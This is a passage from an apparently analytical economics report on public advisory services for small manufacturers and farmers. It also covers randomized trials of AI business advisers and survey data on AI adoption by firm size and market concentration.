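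This result has a serious weakness because a plant has to be open to become a client. Suppose that 1 percent of plants call an adviser each year and that the advice is useless. A plant that closes after one year had a 1 percent chance of becoming a client, while a plant that stays open for ten years had nearly a 10 percent chance. Clients would then look more likely to survive only because surviving plants had more time to sign up. To avoid this bias, a model must count a plant as a client only from the date of its first visit, but Lipscomb and colleagues write that their model could not include factors that change over time. They also controlled for each plant's workforce and output in 2007, and plants that had closed before then had no figures for that year.

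The better survival of clients is therefore weaker evidence than the productivity results, even though the numbers are bigger.

### Client surveys and economic models

Youtie reviewed about 65 evaluations of manufacturing extension from the 1990s and 2000s. Roughly a third relied on asking clients, who were usually pleased. In a 1995 survey by the Government Accountability Office, 73 percent of respondents said their business performance had improved. Clients tended to overestimate their sales gains and underestimate their costs when asked soon after a project, and a few companies accounted for most of the reported benefits.

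Sixteen studies used comparison groups, and their results were less favorable. Clients in Pennsylvania had 3.6 to 5 percent higher labor productivity than similar companies. A study using a benchmarking database found that clients did better on sales and jobs but not on productivity, wages or profits. In New York, clients added 5.7 percent fewer workers than similar companies, possibly because they had become more efficient. In Chicago, clients were more likely than other companies to have adopted new machinery, but the others caught up within a year.

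The most recent evaluation is much more optimistic. The Upjohn Institute's *Study finds 17:1 return on Manufacturing Extension Partnership program* (2024) credits the program with 309,000 jobs and $34.1 billion of GDP in fiscal 2023, and with generating $17.20 in extra federal income tax for every dollar of the $175 million that the federal government spent. An earlier edition put the return at 13.6 to 1 for fiscal 2020. *MEP Program Shows Nearly 13.6 to 1 Return to the Federal Treasury*, from DVIRC, one of the MEP's centers, explains that the researchers entered the results of NIST's client survey into a model of the national economy.

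Such a model can estimate how a client's new sales spread to its suppliers and its workers' local shops, but it cannot show whether the advice caused the sales. The result is also suspiciously large. The average client plant in Lipscomb and colleagues' data had about $21 million of value added in 2007, or roughly $31 million in 2023 prices. Eight thousand such plants would produce about $250 billion a year, so the program would have to account for about a seventh of that. The estimate includes knock-on effects elsewhere, but the matched studies found productivity gains of a few percent at best. Most of the cost-benefit studies that Youtie reviewed found much more plausible returns, between 1 to 1 and 3 to 1.

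### What this means for concentration

None of the three matched studies measured industry concentration, and it is not among the outcomes Youtie lists. Any reduction in concentration from the gains for small plants would be tiny. Plants with fewer than 20 workers made up 78 percent of American factories in 2012 but only 4 percent of manufacturing value added, according to Lipscomb and colleagues. If all of them doubled their output, the larger plants' share would fall from 96 percent to about 92 percent.

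The effect on the number of factories would also be small. Suppose that 40 percent of clients would close within ten years without help, and that the advice itself makes them 18 percent less likely to close at any given time. Advice would then save about 6 plants in every 100. Across all 38,000 clients from 1997 to 2007, that is roughly 2,200 factories out of more than 300,000. Saving a factory could matter a lot to a town where it is the main employer, but the overall effect would not show up in national figures on concentration.

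Saving a plant may not add to the number of small producers, because a client's gain can be a competitor's loss. If a machine shop that gets advice takes an order away from a competitor that gets none, the first survives and the second may close. Comparing the two would count the second shop's loss as part of the benefit, as with the farms that got free lessons. The measure can also mislead when a large company owns the plant, although Jarmin found that single-plant companies were more likely to become clients.

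Many small manufacturers sell parts to much larger companies, which can use their bargaining power to get lower prices when a supplier's costs fall. The rise in productivity suggests that the advised factories kept some of the gain, because price cuts would have lowered their value added. But these studies did not track the prices buyers paid, so they cannot show how much of the gain went to companies such as carmakers. The MEP could have helped small factories survive while most of its benefits went to their customers, as the treadmill theory predicts for farms.

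### Similar services abroad

Other rich countries also pay to advise small manufacturers, in different ways. Japan's prefectures run public technology centers, called *kohsetsushi*, where small companies can have materials tested, use equipment they could not afford, and work with the staff on research. Germany's Fraunhofer institutes do contract research for companies of every size, and public base funding covers about a third of their budget. England's Manufacturing Advisory Service was closer to the American model. From 2002 until the government closed it in 2016, it sent advisers to small factories and subsidized consulting.

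Stephen Ezell and Robert Atkinson's comparison of 16 countries, which Youtie cites, found that many of the foreign programs had moved from helping companies cut costs to helping them develop products and grow, while the MEP had not. That difference would matter if the findings of Lipscomb and colleagues on types of advice are right, since help with raising sales did more for productivity. But copying a foreign program may not work because, as Shapira and colleagues pointed out, each one relies on its own country's universities, laboratories and industries. A Japanese center, for example, lends equipment and expertise that an American adviser would have to find elsewhere.

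Few studies directly compare results. Youtie describes a survey by Roper and colleagues (2010) of manufacturers in Georgia and in similar regions of Britain and Spain. In Georgia, companies that used extension services were more likely than similar companies to introduce new products and processes, but the pattern in the European regions was sharply different. Georgia's service may have been better, or innovative companies may have been more likely to seek public help in Georgia than in Europe. These explanations are hard to distinguish with a survey.

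### The funding fights of 2025 and 2026

Presidents have proposed ending the MEP several times. According to Manufacturing Dive, the first Trump administration repeatedly proposed budgets that would have removed nearly all its funding, and Congress restored the money every time. During the second Trump administration, the Commerce Department withheld money from centers directly.

In April 2025, the Commerce Department declined to renew the contracts of 10 centers, in states from Maine to Hawaii. IndustryWeek's *Manufacturing Extension Partnerships Face Uncertain Future as Trump Pulls Funding* noted that the other states' contracts would expire in stages over the next year, so the department could close the whole network by letting them lapse. Two weeks later, NIST told Congress that it would fund the 10 centers until the end of the fiscal year, but Peters and Cantwell (2025), two Democratic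 senators, wrote that it soon appeared to reverse that decision. IndustryWeek's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress’ Allocation* reported that in October, NIST's acting director announced the end of the program because it was "not consistent with the Secretary's priorities".

Congress then gave the MEP $175 million for 2026 and barred the department from reducing the number of centers, but the delays continued. In April 2026, nine centers reached their renewal date without a contract, and the president's budget for 2027 again proposed ending what it called an "underperforming and unnecessary program", according to IndustryWeek's *Trump's New Budget Eliminates MEPs; Eight States Without Contracts* (2026). The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Defend American Manufacturing Act* (2026), a summary of a bill to protect the program, reported that nearly 90 percent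 of centers had frozen hiring or laid off staff. Two Republicans and two Democrats led the bill in the Senate.

Some funding resumed in the fall. In September, NIST (2026) awarded more than $30 million to centers in 11 states and Puerto Rico. Ohio's funding also returned, with a trade association running the center instead of the state (Putre, *Ohio Manufacturing Extension Partnership Funding Restored*, 2026). In October, Montana's center received $840,000 (MATR, *Manufacturing extension at Montana State awarded $840,000*, 2026).

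The program has survived, but with layoffs and missed contracts. It was easier to disrupt than farm extension because each MEP center depends on an agreement that federal officials must renew, whereas most of the farm money follows the formula in the Smith-Lever Act. States might not replace lost federal money. In a 1998 simulation that Youtie cites, two thirds of states would stop paying if the federal money ended.

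The critics mainly argue that private consultants already sell the same services, and a presidential commission on the deficit made the same argument in 2010. The evidence is mixed. In a 1997 study sponsored by an association of MEP centers, only 7 percent of clients said that the MEP offered the same services as private consultants. Government auditors found that private consultants often considered rural areas too expensive to serve, but that the MEP struggled there too because its centers need paying clients to match their federal grants.

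The MEP also has no equivalent of the Farm Bureau to defend it in Congress. Trade groups do support it, but many manufacturers may not know it exists. When the National Association of Manufacturers surveyed its members in the early 1990s, only 1 percent called the government an important source of help with technology decisions. Youtie suspects that some of the others had used a center without realizing it was a government program, because many centers go by the name of a local university.

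## Randomized trials of advice and AI tools

The studies of advised factories left open whether advice made companies stronger or companies that were already stronger asked for it. A randomized trial avoids this problem because a lottery decides who gets help. If researchers assign 600 businesses by lottery, ambitious and desperate owners should each be split about evenly between the two groups. Any later difference in profits then comes from either the help or chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

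Some lottery winners never use the help, so researchers usually compare everyone who won with everyone who lost. This gives the effect of offering a program, which is smaller than the effect of using it but closer to what a government would get for its money.

Assigning advice by lottery does not stop a trial from counting customers taken from rivals as a gain, a problem that also affected the factory comparisons. If an advised bakery wins its new customers from an unadvised one, the gain would disappear once advisers visited both. Trials also rarely include enough farms to change the price of a crop, so they miss the stage of Cochrane's treadmill at which farmers lose their gains to buyers.

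Most researchers who run randomized trials know that trials are poorly suited to studying how concentrated the gains become. *Experimental Insights on the Constraints to Agricultural Technology Adoption* (Bridle, Magruder and colleagues, 2019) left out land markets, labor markets and effects on third parties, all of which concentration depends on, because they are hard to study this way.

### Advice to farmers

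J-PAL, an MIT research center that specializes in randomized trials, reviewed 41 evaluations of farm advice, mainly in poorer countries, in *Improving agricultural information and extension services to increase small-scale farmer productivity*. Many of the programs taught farmers something and persuaded them to try it, but only 12 of the 41 studies found higher yields or profits. Some of the other programs may also have raised them, because a trial can easily miss a modest gain when some farmers skip the training and farm profits are hard to measure.

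Some of the advice was also bad for the people who received it. Kenya's agriculture ministry recommended the amount of fertilizer that would produce the biggest harvest, which was much more than would earn farmers the most. Seaweed farmers in Bali ignored recommendations that would have raised their output but cut their profits. A government that wants cheap food may reasonably prefer the bigger harvest, but then the program serves consumers more than farmers.

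The trial most relevant to AI tested free kits of an improved rice seed called NERICA in Sierra Leone. Yields rose for farmers who received extension advice with the seed, but not for those who received only the seed. According to J-PAL, the variety helped only if farmers also changed how they grew it. Free access alone might be enough for a technology that fits existing routines, as engineered corn did in the United States.

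Who delivers the advice matters too. In India, text messages about a flood-tolerant rice variety didn't change what farmers knew or planted. When researchers gave seed dealers information and trial kits to pass on, adoption rose 56 percent, at least partly because the dealers wanted to sell more seed. Supporters of agricultural extension value its agents because they have nothing to sell, but in this case the sales motive helped spread a good product.

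Text messages can work when the message is simple. Sugarcane growers in Kenya who got reminders timed to the season had 8 percent higher yields, at two cents a message. The gain did not last into the second season.

Several trials tested whether advice spreads from the farmers who get it to their neighbors, as extension agents have long assumed. In Malawi, farmers who knew more than one trained farmer were 90 percent more likely to adopt a new planting method than farmers who knew none. In Mozambique, most of the farmers who adopted were the trained ones. In western Kenya, neighbors copied a farmer's test plot only if the farmer invited them to watch the planting, fertilizing and harvest. In Mali, women were less likely than men to get the information, even with as much contact with the trained farmer. A program that trains a few farmers and relies on them to teach the rest can therefore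 widen gaps within a village.

Trials of price information come closest to showing who keeps the gain. In Ghana, farmers who received weekly price alerts got 9 percent more for their yams in the first year, mainly by bargaining harder with traders. But J-PAL found no study in which price information raised the average price farmers received across markets. The information helped some farmers get a better deal but did not weaken traders' market power.

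### Management advice to firms

The best-known trial of business advice took place at large textile factories near Mumbai. For *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) paid an international consulting firm to spend five months at each of 14 plants, improving practices such as quality control and stock records. Six other plants got only a one-month diagnosis. Productivity at the advised plants rose 17 percent in the first year. The researchers estimated the extra profit at roughly $300,000 per plant each year, compared with a commercial price of about $250,000 for the consulting. Six comparison plants is very few, though weekly data from each plant partly made up for it.

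In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) revisited the plants nine years after the trial. The advised plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time, but they were still better run than the comparison plants. Many of the new practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. Advising one firm may therefore do little for its competitors, and the benefits of advising a large firm may spread mostly to its own other plants.

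Smaller businesses also gained in Mexico. Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, studied 432 businesses in the state of Puebla, 150 of which were randomly offered a year of subsidized consulting. Productivity and the return on assets improved. Five years later, social security records showed that the businesses offered consulting employed about 50 percent more people than the others. That effect is surprisingly large, especially since only about half of them took up the offer, and a few fast-growing companies could account for much of it.

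*Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2022) reports a trial of a cheaper method with 159 car parts makers in Colombia. Some firms received individual consulting, at about $30,000 each. Others shared a consultant in small groups, an idea taken from farm extension, at about a third of the cost. Both methods improved management practices by 8 to 10 percentage points on the researchers' scale, but only the group version led to significant growth in employment over the next three years. The grouped firms may have learned from each other, but with about 50 firms in each arm, the difference between the two methods could also be partly due to chance.

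These gains are much larger than the few percent that matched comparisons found for American factories. The advice in India was far more intensive, costing about $250,000 a plant compared with around $40,000 per client for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. Firms in India and Mexico may also have had more to learn, since many American factories already kept proper records.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

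*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 trial that tested whether AI could do some of a consultant's job at almost no cost. The researchers recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Half received free use of an adviser on WhatsApp built on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The other half received a standard business guide, which almost none of them seem to have used. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business.

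Owners could ask anything, from how to hatch chickens to how to pay for a bigger shop, and the adviser usually replied with three to five suggestions. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80 percent of the owners had never used generative AI.

On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue and profit over the next two months, but a planned comparison found that its effect differed by how well the business had been doing before the trial. Among owners whose businesses had been below the median, those with the adviser did about 8 percent worse than those without it. Among owners above the median, they did about 15 percent better. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 percent and says only that the gain "may" have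 happened. The gain is less certain because, in the working paper, it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), while the loss easily meets it (p = 0.007).

Otis and colleagues found no sign that stronger owners asked better questions, which could have explained the difference in results. Stronger and weaker owners sent similar numbers of messages about similar topics. From the questions, a computer model could predict no better than chance whether an owner was in the stronger or weaker half. Both groups also received similar advice.

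Weaker and stronger owners differed in which advice they followed. Among weaker owners, 39 percent of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Stronger owners made changes that suited their particular business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a new car-wash detergent. Otis and colleagues conclude that stronger owners were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

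That part of the study is exploratory, and there are other possible explanations. A price cut raises profit only if it brings in enough new customers, and a struggling kiosk on a quiet street may not get them even if its owner has good judgment. Advertising might also take longer than two months to pay off. Some of the weaker owners' losses presumably benefited their customers, who paid less.

The trial was an early test of one model, and current models are far more capable. A better model might ask where the kiosk is before recommending a discount. But the results would still depend on what the owner chose to tell it and how they chose to act.

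### Novices in workplace studies

When employers give AI to their staff, the weakest workers have usually gained the most. The best-known example is a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (summarized by AI Native Landscape). A software company gave its support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. The study compared 5,172 agents whose teams got the assistant at different times, so it was not a randomized trial. Output rose about 15 percent on average. New and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

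Randomized experiments show the same pattern. In a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, described in ZR Research's *Who the Agent Rewards*, GPT-4 improved the work of below-average consultants by 43 percent and that of the others by 17 percent. Outside companies, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* AI narrowed but did not close the gap between people with more and less education. The gap was still there when participants later did an exercise without AI, which suggests that AI did part of the work for them without teaching them to do it.

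| Who used AI | Effect on weaker users | Effect on stronger users | Chosen at random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support agents | Faster and better work | Slightly faster, slightly worse work | No |
| Boston Consulting Group consultants | +43% | +17% | Yes |
| Kenyan business owners | 8–10% lower revenue and profit | Perhaps 15% higher | Yes |

Weak workers gain more partly because they use AI more. In a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, agents with the lowest customer ratings used an AI tool in 39.3 percent of cases, compared with 18.3 percent for those with the highest, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). All of these agents were fairly new, averaging about four months on the job, so the trial provides little evidence about veterans.

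Novices do not always gain from AI, even within a single task. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject, some with ordinary materials and some with AI. The gains depended on people's skill at using AI rather than on what they already knew, and unskilled AI users gained little or did worse. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, describes an experiment with 78 workers at IG Group, a trading company. AI helped marketing specialists and software developers with work outside their own jobs but did not bring them up to the experts' level.

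Newer AI systems that carry out whole projects on their own might favor experts more than the chatbots did. ZR Research cites Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Users who seemed to be novices reached verified success in about 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for more expert users. This does not show that the agent widened the gap, because nobody knows how the novices would have done without it, and many might have had no success at all.

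### Small firms that received AI tools or training

The largest gains so far come from a trial with 515 startups in an online program run by the business school INSEAD (Kim, Kim and Koning 2026, *Mapping AI into Production*). Every startup received AI tools, credits to pay for them and technical training, so the trial did not test the effect of access. The 255 startups in the treatment group also saw case studies of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the other 260 attended workshops on general business topics. Koning was also part of the Kenyan team.

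The program consisted mostly of telling startups what other companies had done. The startups that saw these case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI than the others, completed 12 percent more tasks, and were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They wanted no more staff than the others and about 40 percent less outside investment.

The revenue figure needs careful interpretation because a few successes can double an average that starts near zero. Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that about a third of the startups had any revenue when the trial began, and that the gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 within the ten-week program.

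In the trial, the best results in the treatment group were far better than the best results in the other group. This doesn't prove that the strongest firms gained most, as they did in Kenya, because the startups with those results may not have been the strongest at the start. The one that reached $40,000 began with no revenue. The trial does suggest that advice about AI can widen the gaps between firms that began as near equals, which could also lead to concentration.

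Results were more even on a large shopping website that connects mostly small sellers with customers in over 100 countries. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report seven experiments in which the site added AI to features such as search, product descriptions and answers to customer questions. Effects on sales ranged from nothing detectable to a 16.3 percent increase, with the largest from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. Smaller and newer sellers often seemed to gain more than established ones, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Sellers did not need to choose or learn anything, because the website's engineers added the AI for them.

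The experiments compared shoppers who saw the AI features with shoppers who did not. They could not show what would happen if every shopping site added a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that competition might then cancel some of the gain. They also held prices fixed, so they did not show whether the site would later charge sellers more for the extra sales. Two of the researchers consulted for the company and a third worked for it.

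There is less evidence on training people with AI. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practiced with an AI tool called Vantage scored 67.6 percent on a business plan, compared with 60.5 percent for other students. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), the trial had only 52 students, 16 of them in the comparison group, and a better business plan may not lead to a more profitable business.

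More direct tests are under way. *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (Pereira-Lopez et al., 2025) tests AI Klub, a series of workshops for small and medium-sized Czech companies, and is listed as ongoing in the trial registry. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) tests a short online course in Chile. In *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, Cirera has assigned AI tools to some of 600 unregistered businesses and plans a final survey in 2027.

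Randomized trials are also testing Farmer.Chat, a farm-advice chatbot from the nonprofit Digital Green. The trials cover 600 villages in Kenya, according to *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, and 317 in Ethiopia, where the work runs until the end of 2027. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* gives some reason for optimism, citing a pooled analysis in which older digital services, such as text messages and recorded calls, raised crop yields overall. It also notes that some early services did very little.

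### Narrower gaps in a task, wider gaps between firms

The workplace studies and the Kenyan trial probably both describe real effects. A support agent answers a customer's question, which the employer has already decided is worth answering, while a business owner has to decide what to do. Otis and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments gave people a narrow task for which the AI's help was mostly good or mostly bad, whereas the Kenyan owners each received about two dozen suggestions and had to choose among them.

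Suppose two café owners use AI to write their menus. A customer would score the menus 40 and 80 out of 100 without AI and 75 and 85 with it, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 10. The AI then suggests ten changes to each business. A good change adds $100 a month to profit and a bad one reduces it by $50. The better owner picks three good changes and one bad one and gains $250 a month. The weaker owner picks one good change and three bad ones and loses $50 a month. AI has narrowed the gap in menu quality but widened the gap in income by $300 a month.

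Size can have the same effect without any difference in judgment. If AI helps novices most, a company that employs a thousand of them may gain the most. A family business with two experienced workers gains less and has to compete with the larger company's lower costs. The distribution of gains also depends heavily on whether the novices keep their jobs. Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the experiments mostly capture AI helping workers and provide less evidence about AI replacing them. If AI makes a company's weakest workers nearly as good as its best, the company may keep them all or decide that it no longer needs the weakest.

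The trials provide almost no evidence about the AI suppliers' share of the gains. The Kenyan owners used the adviser for free and the startups had credits, so neither trial shows how much of the gain would be left after paying for the AI. But a startup that finds 44 percent more uses for AI will probably buy more of it once the credits run out, which would benefit the company that sells the model.

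### Which of these a government could run

The Mexican and Colombian consulting programs were close to an extension service for firms. A state agency ran the Mexican program, and the Colombian one was a pilot for the Colombian government. In Chile, researchers worked with the Ministry of Social Development to test a program that combined training with cash for people starting tiny businesses. J-PAL reports that the program raised employment and income, but it is hard to separate the effect of the training from that of the cash.

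Indian-style consulting would be hard for a government to afford on a large scale. Providing it to 8,000 factories a year, about as many as the Manufacturing Extension Partnership serves, would cost $2 billion, while the partnership's budget is about $300 million. Online lessons are much cheaper. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Measuring the Effectiveness of Online Skills Training for Female Microenterprises* describes a trial in Guatemala and Mexico in which 1,513 women's businesses got live classes and 695 got materials to study on their own. The live classes had positive effects, so having a teacher seems to matter even over video.

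The startup trial tested case studies, which a public agency could produce cheaply. But the participants were ambitious young companies that had applied to a business school's program, with a median team of four people, small enough to reorganize quickly. A hardware store with 30 employees and an old accounting system might get much less from the same case studies.

A government could offer the Kenyan AI adviser to every small business in its country at low cost. On the trial's evidence, that would have done nothing for the average business and hurt the weaker half, the businesses that supporters of extension most want to help. Adding a human adviser to help owners choose among the suggestions might solve this, but it would bring back most of the cost. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI adoption in SMEs* describes a trial relevant to this choice. Every firm attends a half-day workshop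 and leaves with a plan for using AI, and some firms then get AI tools or help carrying out the plan. The design resembles the one in Sierra Leone, where some farmers got only the seed and others got the seed and an adviser.

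## Surveys and market data on who uses AI and who is paid for it

A typical trial covers a few hundred businesses, so it cannot show how many firms in a country use AI or which companies they pay for it. Researchers use government surveys, payment records and company accounts to answer those questions. These sources cover far more firms, but they don't show what those firms would have done without AI.

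### Adoption by size of firm

The Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 American businesses every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the period ending October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the latest six surveys for each size of firm.

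| Employees | Share using AI, six surveys to October 4, 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The largest firms are nearly twice as likely to use AI as firms with fewer than 50 employees, but below 50 employees size makes almost no difference. The smallest firms are slightly more likely to use AI than firms with 5 to 19 employees, perhaps because an owner with two staff can just open a chatbot. This suggests that AI is not expensive to start using, since high startup costs should put the smallest firms furthest behind.

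AI use also varies by industry. In May 2026, 39.7 percent of information businesses used AI, compared with about 14 percent of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). But *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, a working paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that across countries, larger firms' higher uptake was not due to the industries they were in.

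The gap between large and small firms is wider in the OECD's figures. OECD (2026) reports that 52.0 percent of large firms and 17.4 percent of small ones used AI in 2025. *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026), from the international small-business association ICSB, reports that the gap grew by 11 percentage points in two years, as use rose from 30.4 to 52.1 percent among large firms and from 7 to 17.5 percent among small ones.

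But large firms were 4.3 times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2023, and only 3 times as likely in 2025. When two groups adopt a technology at the same pace and one starts earlier, the gap between them in percentage points widens for a while and then closes. The gap between large and small farms followed roughly that course with Green Revolution seed. The OECD's figures are about equally consistent with small firms being permanently disadvantaged and with their being a few years behind.

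JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracked payments by 4.6 million small firms with accounts at the bank. The share that had ever paid for an AI service rose from 5.2 percent in 2023 to 17.7 percent at the end of 2025. It was 26.1 percent among businesses with employees and 15.3 percent among those without. Having employees mattered more than revenue. Businesses that had employees but took in under $250,000 a year were more likely to have paid for AI (27.6 percent) than businesses that took in more but had no employees (19 percent). JPMorganChase suggests that people who work alone lack the time and skills to set AI up. If so, having someone set it up for them would help them more than a subsidy.

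Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, reports much higher figures, with 56.8 percent of its customers paying for AI in October 2026 (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, describes the Ramp figure as a share of "all businesses", but it covers only businesses that use Ramp. Small businesses lag in Ramp's data, as they do in the other sources.

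### Why the figures disagree and date quickly

*Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) compares three American measures from the end of 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI in the Census survey, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in another survey, and the Atlanta Fed's business survey gave 78 percent. The Census Bureau counts a landscaping company with ten workers the same as a bank with 40,000. The Atlanta Fed weights firms by headcount, so if the bank's executive reports any AI use there, all 40,000 workers count toward the 78 percent. The Census method is the right one for a question about small producers, because a few large employers can largely determine the result when firms are weighted by headcount.

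Changes to the survey questions make trends harder to measure. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use by large American companies seemed to be falling. About 12 percent of firms with 250 or more employees then reported using AI, but the Census Bureau was asking only about AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about AI use in "any of its business functions". By February 2026 around 30 percent of large firms reported using AI, and it is not known how much of that increase was real. On October 19, 2026, the bureau changed the question again to comply with an executive order, and it now asks whether businesses use "Super Intelligence or SI".

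Firms' plans to use AI have predicted near-term adoption fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption had reached that level by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In the following winter and spring, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months, and adoption in early October was slightly above that range.

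### Light users and heavy users

Firms that have adopted AI may use it very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census study of the winter of 2025–26, found that 57 percent of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected jobs or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

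Most small firms that use AI use it in limited ways. In a 2026 OECD survey of more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms, 61 percent used AI, but 76 percent were at an early stage, according to Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI*. The OECD found these firms through online platforms, so they were probably more comfortable with computers than most. Even so, the OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) lists lack of time, maintenance costs and skills gaps as the main obstacles to using digital tools well.

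Spending is even more uneven. The median small business that paid for AI in JPMorganChase's data spent about $28 a month in 2025, roughly the price of one subscription. Among Ramp's customers in October 2026, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month, firms in the top 10 percent spent $801, and firms in the top 1 percent spent $10,200. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. Most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so many of the heaviest users of AI are probably not large firms.

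Even the heavy use seems to depend on staff. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked at when Ramp's customers use tokens, the small chunks of text by which developers measure and bill AI use. If AI agents were working around the clock, token use should be about the same on weekends as on weekdays. But Sunday's share of the week's tokens fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. This is good evidence that people start most of the work, but weaker evidence that they supervise it, since an agent started on Tuesday morning may run alone until that night.

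The number of adopters is therefore a poor target for a diffusion program, because a plumber who buys one subscription and forgets about it counts as much as a software firm that has rebuilt its work around AI.

### Whether AI makes large firms larger

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, studied American public companies from 2010 to 2018. They measured each company's investment in AI by the share of its staff whose résumés showed AI skills. Where that share rose by one standard deviation more than at other companies, sales grew about 20 percent more and employment 18 percent more. The link was much stronger at companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

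Growing companies hire more of everyone, including AI specialists, so growth could have caused the investment. To test this, Babina and colleagues looked at companies that had long recruited from universities strong in AI research. When AI took off, those companies found specialists more easily, for reasons that had little to do with their own prospects, and they also grew faster. That makes it more plausible that AI investment caused growth. Most of the growth came from new products, and productivity did not rise.

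In those years, companies used AI by hiring specialists to build prediction systems from the company's own data, which suits companies with a lot of data. Small firms can now rent a capable model for $20 a month. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) repeated the analysis with job advertisements instead of résumés and extended it to 2025. The table shows the change in an industry associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in its share of AI job ads.

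| Outcome in the industry | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest company's share of sales | +8 percentage points | No detectable change |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | About +30% | No detectable change |
| Markup of price over cost | About +5% | About +4% |

Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. When AI first gets cheaper, the large firms that already use it grow by taking customers from the rest. When it gets cheaper still, small firms adopt it too and win back some of those customers. In the model, concentration rises until about 15 percent of firms use AI and falls afterward. They put current American adoption at about 18 percent and conclude that concentration should now fall as AI spreads.

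That conclusion depends on how the Census Bureau words its question. The 18 percent matches the rate under the broader wording. Under the earlier wording, the rate was no higher than about 13 percent for firms of any size in September 2025, which would put the United States on the rising side of the hump. Job ads are also a worse measure of AI use than they used to be. A restaurant chain that gives its managers chatbots may never advertise for an AI specialist, so some industries that now use a lot of AI will look as if they use little. That alone could weaken the link with concentration. Still, the link with markups remained, which suggests that the ads continue to measure something.

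If companies that use AI raise their markups, meaning their prices relative to their costs, they keep some of the saving instead of passing it on to customers. But Firooz and colleagues measure markups as sales relative to the cost of goods sold. A company that replaces factory clerks with software may move the expense into overhead, which would raise its measured markup even if its prices stayed the same. In their model, a subsidy of about 3 percent of adopters' revenue does the most good, because a larger one would raise markups too much.

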